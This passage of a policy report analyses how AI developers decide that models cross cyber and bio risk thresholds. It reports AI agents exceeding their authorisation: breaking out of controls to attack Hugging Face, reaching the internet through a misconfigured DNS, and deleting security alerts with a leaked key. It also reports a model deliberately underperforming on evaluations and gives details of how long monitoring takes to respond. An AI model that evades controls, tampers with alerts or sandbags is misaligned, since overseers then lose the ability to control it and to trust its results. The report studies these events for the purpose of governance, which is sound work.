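This incident has better outside evidence than most of the criminal cases, because investigators from outside OpenAI could examine the agents' behaviour on site. However, six days is a short time to examine 1,200 agents, and OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident. OpenAI also redacted the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI has still not disclosed some matters.

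Claude models had also reached outside systems during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment, whereas OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident circumvented the controls around them.

For misuse, the Hugging Face incident is mainly evidence of capability. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face was a working company with real users and security, and the agents reached it from somebody else's network. That makes it harder to argue that agents succeed only in artificial conditions. A model that can do this to improve a test score could presumably also do it at a criminal's request.

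But no criminal had access to that model. OpenAI had also weakened its safeguards for the test, so the incident does not show that a customer could have got the same help from a product on sale. The agents started on OpenAI's own computers and could draw on far more computing power than most criminals can afford. An attacker who opened 1,200 sessions on ordinary accounts would have to pay for them and risk detection. Some criminals now reduce both problems by stealing other customers' access. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen access keys. The keys' owners were billed for the usage, and their normal traffic helped hide the attacks.

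The incident also shows that a developer can cause harm while measuring how dangerous a model is, a risk OpenAI has had to address in its safety rules.

### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of attack can happen. The FortiGate and Mexican cases show that criminals have used commercial AI models against real organisations on a large scale, and the evidence does not come only from companies that sell the models. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can break into a real company without step-by-step human direction. The evidence for the most autonomous criminal attacks still comes largely from Anthropic's own reports.

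We learn much less from case reports about how common such attacks are. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, so readers can't tell whether they came from a hundred attempts or a hundred thousand. Investigators are also more likely to find careless attackers. Amazon could describe the FortiGate campaign in such detail because the attacker had left the files on an open server. A more careful criminal with the same tools might have remained unknown.

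The cases also don't measure how much AI added. The FortiGate attacker got into about 15 devices a day, and criminals were using ordinary software to guess passwords long before language models existed. AWS infers a large effect from the number and variety of custom tools, which would normally suggest a well-funded team. The inference is reasonable, but nobody observed the same attacker working without AI. Anthropic's September report tries to assess uplift in speed, scale and depth, and has the same problem.

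A before-and-after comparison is more feasible for a group with a long history. Security companies had tracked Midnight Blizzard for years before the operations that Anthropic describes. If they published how long the group used to take to replace malware after defenders detected it, and how long it takes now, the difference would be a rough measure of what the agents contribute, though it would also include any other improvements the group had made.

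## How developers and evaluators decide that a threshold has been crossed

Developers usually have to judge a model before any customer has used it, so they can't wait for case reports. They first judge whether the model has the abilities that a threshold describes, and then whether safeguards reduce the danger enough to release it. At OpenAI, leadership makes the final decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

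### OpenAI's designations from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Model | OpenAI's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Treated as High in biology, without definitive evidence | Release with extra refusals and expert review of suspicious requests |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence | Release with monitoring, and identity checks for frequent users of risky functions |
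| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Pause of internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity | Release two days later, with advanced cyber functions for a small group |

The evidence on ChatGPT Agent was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions, but it was better at tasks that required searching many sources. SecureBio gave it ten such questions from a very hard biology test. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent.

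Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI gave the agent the High label because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together take a model across it. This is a good way to handle risk creep. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards, although he could not be sure that it would enable a novice to cause harm. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to act before the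 evidence was definitive. In August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label for the same reason.

The cyber label came later. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided that GPT-5.3-Codex might have done so. OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a minimum score for each test, which it calls a canary threshold. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

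OpenAI describes passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The hacking puzzles have scripted solutions, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks are not hardened. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for High. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the simulated networks was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, though one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, where Astra later solved nine of ten.

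OpenAI also had to decide which successes to count. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model then failed the scenario. Recording a failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure the intended skill. But real networks contain similar mistakes, and an intruder would benefit from them.

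Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious in public than the system card. Fortune (2026) reports that he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company wrote in its own post that it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI later applied the same kind of safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

OpenAI published very little evidence in its first announcement about Astra, on 7 August. It wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, but gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that the assessment was preliminary and that Astra did not yet have the Critical label. On 1 September, OpenAI described benchmark results and the attacks on a browser and an operating system.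 It published the system card, with Irregular's results, on the day of release. Outsiders therefore could not examine the full evidence before OpenAI made its decision.

### Three standards of proof

A developer could treat a model as having crossed a threshold when tests demonstrate the dangerous ability, when the model more likely than not has it, or when tests fail to rule it out. OpenAI used the third standard, called a precautionary designation, for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and, in August, Astra. Anthropic came closer to the second when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

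OpenAI's September finding relies on demonstrated attacks, but it still involves a judgement of probability because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described only a few successful attacks on such systems.

Whether a model is labeled High can depend entirely on the standard of evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has High cyber ability. A model with that ability always passes the three canary tests, and a weaker model passes them 30% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises to 20/(20 + 24), or about 45%. The developer would apply the label if its standard is that the ability can't be ruled out, but not if the ability must be demonstrated or more likely than not. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI faced the same kind of problem with GPT-5.3-Codex.

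Which standard is best depends on the cost of each mistake. A wrong "yes" imposes safeguards on a model that does not need them, and a wrong "no" leaves a dangerous model without them. A developer that wants to minimise the expected cost should apply the safeguards when

probability of the ability > cost of a wrong "yes" ÷ (cost of a wrong "yes" + cost of a wrong "no")

The table attaches an illustrative probability to each standard.

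| Standard | Minimum probability | When it minimises expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not ruled out | 5% | A wrong "no" costs 19 times as much as a wrong "yes" |
| More likely than not | 50% | Both mistakes cost the same |
| Demonstrated | 95% | A wrong "yes" costs 19 times as much as a wrong "no" |

The precautionary standard is easiest to defend for catastrophic harm, because a developer can relax safeguards that prove unnecessary but cannot undo an attack. Waiting for a demonstration is particularly risky because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also underperform deliberately. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry.

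Wrongly deciding that a model has crossed a threshold still causes problems. Astra's safeguards deny ordinary users nearly all help with writing exploits, including those who want to test their own defences. OpenAI expected the checks to inconvenience users more at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If developers label every new model dangerous, the labels become less useful for identifying the models that need the most attention.

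Some precautions also burden developers more than others. Isolating a test environment takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so even a small probability of danger can justify it. Holding back a finished product is a much greater burden. OpenAI's approach to Astra roughly fits this reasoning. It tightened internal security as soon as it could not rule out Critical, and continued testing before it applied the formal label.

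A precautionary classification is harder to remove than to apply. In biology, OpenAI still treats Astra as High because the model exceeded the cut-off on three of four tests. Two of those tests may be too easy to distinguish between current models, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. On a third set of questions, about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the cut-off of 80%, but scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This rule keeps refusals from hiding an ability, but it also makes a safer model look more capable because it refuses more often. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

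OpenAI also has to decide when a model is below a threshold. It rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper relatives of Astra, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity when it released them. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the "totality of the evidence". GPT-6 Sol's best success rate on the recent browser-engine flaws was 5.5%, compared with 31.5% for Astra, and it broke one target in Sandbox Bench, compared with Astra's ten. It also showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High.

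The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a new model with a reference model in this way to identify material changes in ability. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the reference model carries over to the new one. The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to question this reference, because the main model behind the break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was a different model, and nobody has established that Hugging Face's systems were hardened in the framework's sense.

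### Releasing a model that meets Critical

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm. OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm would be with safeguards in place, and may release even a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

For Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophes caused by malicious users: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It assessed how far Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money and effort that well-funded attackers and smaller groups would need. It also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without a user asking. The Safety Advisory Group made a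 recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided they were sufficient.

Whether safeguards reduce risk sufficiently is a separate judgement from whether a model is Critical. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without safeguards would add a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, or $1 billion a year in expected harm. Safeguards that prevent 90% of such attacks would reduce that to $100 million a year, and safeguards that prevent 99% would reduce it to $10 million. The model would be Critical in every case. Somebody has to choose a limit to decide whether either remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure for "sufficiently".

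OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It therefore never publicly classed the model as Critical while considering it inadequately protected, which is when the framework's requirement to halt development would have been most visible. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and release, and held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August. But some of these pauses were a response to the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the threshold itself.

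*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework's text does not ensure that OpenAI will take any particular measure to reduce risk. OpenAI did take burdensome measures in the Astra case, but this does not refute the argument, because a company can do more than its policy requires.

Crossing a threshold also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a current danger to the public. If Astra's safeguards work as OpenAI claims, an ordinary customer gets much less offensive help from it than the label suggests. The danger would increase if somebody stole the model's weights or published a reliable jailbreak, even though the label would stay the same. For this reason, OpenAI commits in its framework to keep reassessing safeguards.

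Harm can also occur before a developer treats any model as having crossed a threshold. The attacks on Mexican government agencies began about two months before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. Risk also depends on where a model is used. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the laboratory than they would have been as a product.

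### Why similar models receive different labels

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed about equally well on AISI's hardest hacking puzzles, but the companies treated them differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and rated no model before Astra above High. According to Sherwood News, Anthropic limited the full version of Mythos to a small group of trusted partners after it quickly found thousands of flaws in widely used software.

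Anthropic's models have no cyber label partly because its current policy has no cyber threshold. Under the policy's older wording, Mythos would have been a strong candidate for one. The missing label is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's models are less capable than OpenAI's.

Because Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to added expected harm, its analysts also need to consider which attackers would use the model, what they can already do, and how well defenders would respond. If software makers fixed flaws faster, a model could fall below the threshold without changing. OpenAI's Critical threshold is less sensitive to such changes, although stronger defences could eventually change which targets count as hardened.

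| Developer | What the cyber judgement depends on | How a similar model could be treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ability to attack hardened targets without human guidance | Labelled High or Critical, then released if safeguards are sufficient |
| Anthropic | Company's discretion, with no cyber threshold in the current policy | Restricted to trusted partners without a cyber label |
| Google DeepMind | Additional expected harm from high-impact attacks | Outcome depends partly on attackers and defenders |

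Differences in testing can also produce different labels. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents in its attacks on real products. A developer that gave the same model a single agent and a few hours might conclude it was much less capable. Even if the results were identical, a precautionary developer would apply a label sooner than one that waited for a demonstration. Outside tests of several companies' models under the same conditions are a better basis for comparison than the labels.

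### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators test models and sometimes investigate incidents, but their access varies. Irregular tested a nearly finished version of GPT-5.3-Codex and allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge. SecureBio tested Astra with the production classifiers turned off, and also received a version trained not to refuse biological requests. This kind of access matters because a test of the ordinary product may measure whether the model refuses rather than what it can do.

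AISI had more limited access to Astra before release. Its contribution to the system card covered how well others can monitor the model's reasoning, and it did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent. AISI had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of the expected summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. It published its results on the hardened network Zero Energy in December, three months after the release, so they could be used to check OpenAI's decision but came too late to influence it.

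METR's best-documented role in these events also came afterwards, when it helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in within limits that OpenAI set. Such investigations can correct a company's account of what happened but cannot replace testing before release.

None of these organisations has a formal vote in OpenAI's decision. They can supply evidence and, if their agreements allow it, publish their disagreement. OpenAI chose stricter labels than Irregular's results alone would have required. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although the model solved none of Irregular's long attacks, and rated Astra as Critical although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is some evidence that OpenAI does not simply use outside tests to justify weaker safeguards. A case where the evaluator was more worried than the developer would be a harder test of the evaluator's influence,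 but neither of these was such a case.

Governments can put more pressure on a company. Sherwood News reports that the US government gave Anthropic verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of its public Fable 5 model. Anthropic played down its importance and said the technique could affect other companies' models. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a court would find it difficult to settle a dispute over whether a network was "hardened".

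### How the frameworks scored on risk management

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

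| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The first two rows matter most for threshold decisions. Developers need risk models to explain how an ability leads to harm, and a stated risk tolerance to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A framework that combined every company's best work would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that the companies cannot solve this problem just by copying one another.

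Governance looks easier to improve, because companies can borrow practices from older industries. At the time of the study, seven of the twelve frameworks earned no credit for internal audits, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a company might have stronger controls than its framework describes. The scores also required subjective judgement, and Anthropic's applies to an older version of its policy, which it has since rewritten. The study acknowledges that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, but most of the frameworks also fell far short of what other AI companies had already promised.

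### The evidence that stays private

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. The full report, which informed the release decision, contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI has also withheld the biological scenarios it uses to test safeguards.

Critics object that outsiders then have to trust the company. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on that model's release, says that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard for High models would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Outsiders also have to trust the judgement that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, because readers of the summary cannot tell whether the full report contains serious weaknesses or disagreements.

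OpenAI's reason for secrecy is convincing for unpatched flaws, working jailbreaks and the exact rules of a classifier, because publishing these would make attacks easier before defenders could respond. It is much less convincing for the number of products that Astra failed to break, the residual risk OpenAI considers acceptable, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. An attacker would gain little from this information, while outsiders could use it to judge how cautious the decision was.

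Developers can safely show a few trusted people some details that are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI, for example, shared its biological scenarios with selected third parties for feedback and validation. Reviewers with similar access to the full report on Astra's cyber safeguards could publish their conclusion without revealing how to defeat those safeguards. Their review would be more credible if OpenAI could not choose the reviewers or prevent them from publishing a negative verdict.

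## How the frameworks have been revised, and how they should be

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework well before any model approached the abilities it describes, as the company pointed out when it announced its preliminary findings on Astra. Anthropic's policy is slightly older. Both companies changed their rules in 2026, when their models were reaching the thresholds. Anthropic loosened one of its central promises. OpenAI added many new controls but does not appear to have published the revised framework it promised in August.

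### The revisions of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February. It introduced roadmaps for the company's safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. A pause now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

In May, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). The two documents describe the most dangerous cyber abilities in nearly the same words but define severe harm very differently. In the governance framework, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths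 or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in losses would meet that definition but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

The governance framework also has a cyber tier below High. This tier, Tier 1, covers models that give material technical help to live attacks using known methods, including campaigns against several organisations. Much of what criminals did with AI in 2025 and 2026 fits that description. OpenAI therefore has a category for current misuse, but ranks it as the least concerning.

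The larger change began on 18 August with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it was changing its approach because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence on Astra. It tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which until then had not covered all training and use of models with tools. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, a change the press called a rewrite.

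In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the new controls by stage. During research, models run in sandboxes without live internet access. Employees then use them for practical work inside the company before customers get access. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behaviour and the controls around it once it has wider access.

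These posts describe what OpenAI does, but they don't replace the framework. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. In November, it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol under the existing categories and found that both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Without a revised text, outsiders cannot tell which of the new controls OpenAI has committed to keeping.

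The GPT-6.2 results also show a problem with the old categories, which have no level above Critical for later models if they become much more dangerous. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts on the set of recent browser-engine flaws. GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. Critical now covers both Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and Sol, a model meant for everyday work at a quarter of the price.

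Five changes would address weaknesses that became visible in 2026. Developers already do some of these things, but mostly without a published commitment.

### Letting confirmed misuse trigger safeguards

A developer could let either confirmed misuse or test results trigger stronger safeguards. If investigators established that an agent had moved through a victim's network with little human direction, the developer would apply the next level's safeguards to the agent's underlying model, regardless of its test scores.

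The attacks on Mexican government agencies are a good argument for this, because they began before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. A successful attack also shows that criminals will use an ability and that it works against a real organisation, which a laboratory test does not show.

OpenAI already acts on the model behaviour it observes. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured domain-name service to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Both decisions concerned unauthorised behaviour by models rather than misuse,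 but neither depended on a model crossing a capability threshold.

The main objection is that this trigger would penalise the developers who look hardest for misuse. Suppose criminals carry out 50 serious attacks with each of two companies' models, and one company detects 40 while the other detects 10. If the trigger were 20 detected attacks, only the more vigilant company would have to add safeguards.

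A developer can reduce this problem by using a type of event as the trigger, such as one confirmed autonomous intrusion, and by counting cases that victims and security firms report. Developers should use evidence of misuse only to add safeguards. If a lack of known cases could justify removing safeguards, developers would have a reason not to investigate.

### Assessing the model with its tools and permissions

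Frameworks usually set thresholds for a model, but an attacker uses a model inside a scaffold, with particular tools, permissions and budget. Developers could assess that whole system and repeat the assessment whenever an important part changes. OpenAI's governance framework already includes a limited version of this. The company may have to update its report on a model if it integrates that model into its systems in a way that materially increases the risk.

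Astra shows why permissions matter. Its Critical label covers both the version for ordinary users, which hardly ever completes a demonstration exploit, and the version for verified users, which nearly always does.

The difficulty is the number of possible systems. Four sets of tools, three permission levels, three budgets and two sets of safeguards would make 72 combinations. Customers also build scaffolds that the developer never sees.

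Developers don't need to test them all. For the capability threshold, they could test the strongest system that a well-funded attacker could plausibly build if the model's safeguards failed. For the release decision, they could test each product as customers will receive it. A new permission, such as access to a company's internal messages, would require a new release assessment but not a full reassessment of the model.

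### Requiring safeguards during development

OpenAI's 2025 framework already requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But a company finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it, and the test may involve giving a powerful agent tools and weakening its safeguards. The development safeguards therefore have to be in place before the company knows the result.

The Hugging Face incident showed this weakness. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin, the company was not monitoring the main model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that applied only to models already rated Critical would not have helped. A developer could instead assume that each new model is one level more dangerous than the last until tests show otherwise.

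OpenAI has moved in this direction and now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those industries.

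Under its August targets, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour. OpenAI later built Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but nearly all of that hour would pass before anyone gave the instruction. This is fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but too slow to prevent a theft that takes ten minutes.

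The strongest objection is that these measures are expensive and slow down work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and reports that the new security standards have caused great expense and delay. A less careful rival can avoid these burdens, and the delays also affect safety research. OpenAI tried to limit that effect by moving its safety and alignment work into the new environments first.

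Development safeguards can also fail, as they did on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its stronger network controls. But that incident is a reason to use several layers of protection. The burden on careful developers is a better reason to require the same safeguards of everyone than to drop them.

### Setting dates for reviewing threat models

A threat model can become outdated even if it was accurate when written. Many developers promise in their frameworks to update the policy periodically, and METR lists this as a common element. A firmer commitment would set a date by which the developer must check each threat model against new attacks, tools and test results, and publish any changes.

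OpenAI's governance framework includes an assessment at least once every 12 months, which may be too infrequent for cyberattacks. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.4-fold in six months and 1.6-fold in three. A yearly review could easily miss the period in which a threat goes from implausible to common. Biological threats that depend on laboratory skill may change more slowly, so the same schedule need not apply to every threat.

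When reviews happen on fixed dates, staff may treat them as paperwork, and each one gives the company another chance to weaken its rules. The governance framework helps with the first problem by requiring OpenAI, when it accepts a model's risks, to document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For example, a company could write that its decision depends on the assumption that no open-weight model can complete a certain attack. Reviewers would then have a specific claim to check, and the company would have to reconsider as soon as the claim became false, even if the next review was months away.

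### Stating thresholds as levels of risk

A developer could also define its thresholds by how much risk of harm it will accept. For instance, it might promise that a model will not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points, compared with a world where attackers had only 2021 tools. It would then use its capability tests to estimate the increase.

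A numerical limit would give concrete meaning to the requirement in OpenAI's 2025 framework that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards barely specify the level of assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. With a numerical limit, outsiders could at least compare the company's decision against it.

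A fixed baseline would also prevent a gradual rise in risk from going unnoticed when each model is compared only with recent ones. OpenAI's governance framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, but its cyber tiers have no baseline year. Tier 2 refers to "substantial capability uplift" for small organisations, and an analyst could reach very different conclusions depending on whether they measured that uplift against 2021 or against last month's models.

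The main objection is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. A company could choose assumptions that keep its estimate just below the limit, and the estimate's precision might make it look more scientific than it is.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. Ordinary search engines now give AI-generated answers, so participants in a trial can't search the web as people did in 2021. Defenders have new tools too. Researchers would have to restrict both sides to 2021 tools or estimate what the result would have been.

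Risk levels should guide the choice of capability thresholds but not replace them yet. A developer could publish the risk it considers acceptable, the range of its risk estimate, and the capability result at which it would act. If the range were very wide, the developer could use the upper end, following the same precautionary reasoning that OpenAI applied to ChatGPT Agent.

### A threshold rewritten

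Before version 3, Anthropic's policy referred to models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks. This wording does not specify whom the model helps, how well protected the victim is or what counts as significant. The table, created for this report, illustrates a more precise version covering inexperienced attackers. Its numbers are invented.

| Part | Rewritten wording |
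|---|---|
| Actor | One person with ordinary programming skills, no experience of breaking into networks, two weeks and $5,000 |
| Target | A network of at least 100 machines with current security updates, multi-factor login and a security team on duty; the attacker starts outside and must gain enough control to stop the organisation's work for a day |
| Baseline | The same kind of person with a search engine and free hacking tools, but no language model |
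| Evidence | Any one of these: a trial cannot rule out an increase of 10 percentage points in the success rate; an agent with a one-sentence goal succeeds alone in at least two of ten attempts; investigators confirm a real case |
| Response | Within a day, the developer limits the relevant functions to verified users and moves all testing to isolated environments; wider release waits until an outside reviewer has published a verdict on the safeguards |
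| Review | Every six months, and after any confirmed case |

If 1,000 people like this attempted such an attack each year, an increase of 10 percentage points in their chance of success would add 100 successful attacks a year.

Suppose a developer runs the trial on a simulated network with 60 people in each group. One person succeeds without the model and six succeed with it, an increase of about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 19 points. The trial doesn't show an increase of 10 points, but it can't rule one out, so the developer must respond. If only one person in each group had succeeded, the interval's upper end would have been about 7 points, and the trial would not have triggered the threshold.

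The rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials. A trial with ten people in each group could almost never rule out an increase of 10 points, so a company that wanted to clear its model would have to recruit more participants. Under a rule that required proof of danger, a company would benefit from running a trial too small to detect an increase.

None of the known tests or attacks clearly meets the rewritten threshold. The agents that solved Zero Energy started inside the network and faced no security team. The FortiGate attacker was fairly unskilled but failed against up-to-date systems. A developer would have to run a new trial that tests the threshold's conditions to tell whether its model had crossed it, whereas under the old wording it could use the existing results to argue that the model had or had not.

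The precision of this wording also means that it does not cover skilled groups working for states, or a beginner who disables a hospital that has outdated equipment. The developer would need separate thresholds for these threats. It might also want a general clause for dangers it did not anticipate, but applying that clause would again require judgement. The clause should allow the developer to add safeguards, but never excuse it from a specific threshold that its model has crossed.

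### Changing a commitment after a model reaches it

Critics and developers disagree most sharply about whether a company may rewrite a rule that has begun to restrict it. Critics think a threshold should bind the company before competition and money make stopping difficult, and that a promise has no effect if the company changes it once it starts to apply. They can point to Anthropic, which dropped its unconditional promise to pause in a year when rivals were releasing new models every few weeks.

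John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, gives a version of this view in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. He argues that the people now adding safeguards told others more than a year earlier that they were needed, but didn't adopt them themselves. He concludes that AI companies cannot police themselves and need outside oversight.

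Developers reply that they wrote the early thresholds with very little evidence. Keeping vague wording such as "many" hardened systems would not make anyone safer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends that governments agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn more.

They also argue that one company's halt does not remove the threat. Nick Mo, the chief executive of Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models have similar capabilities today and that criminals already use versions without refusals. He thinks limiting access for legitimate customers only makes defence harder. His claim about capability is doubtful, because AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were several months behind on cyber tasks. A halt by the leading developer could therefore still give defenders time. But it would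 not stop other developers from catching up, and the benefit would shrink if the halt lasted longer than the lead.

The argument about rivals is weaker than it seems, because a company can reduce a danger without eliminating it. Also, if every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, closely matched companies will all continue, even if they would all prefer to stop. A conditional promise is more useful if it also states what the company will do when its rivals agree to the same limit.

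Whether a revision makes a framework stricter or looser matters more than the fact that the company revised it. OpenAI's August changes made its framework stricter than the 2025 text by extending monitoring to models below the Critical level, while Anthropic's revision removed a restriction.

A simple rule could preserve the value of a commitment while letting companies learn from new evidence. Stricter wording would apply immediately, while looser wording would apply only after public notice. Looser wording would never apply to a model the company had already begun to assess, so the company would gain nothing by changing the text to release that model. OpenAI's governance framework provides for a list of changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of a material update, so the public may learn about a loosened rule only after the company has used it. Requiring advance notice would delay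 a company that had good reasons to relax a crude threshold by a few weeks.

Such a rule would still be voluntary, and only a regulator or a court could prevent a company from dropping it along with the threshold.

### Legal duties

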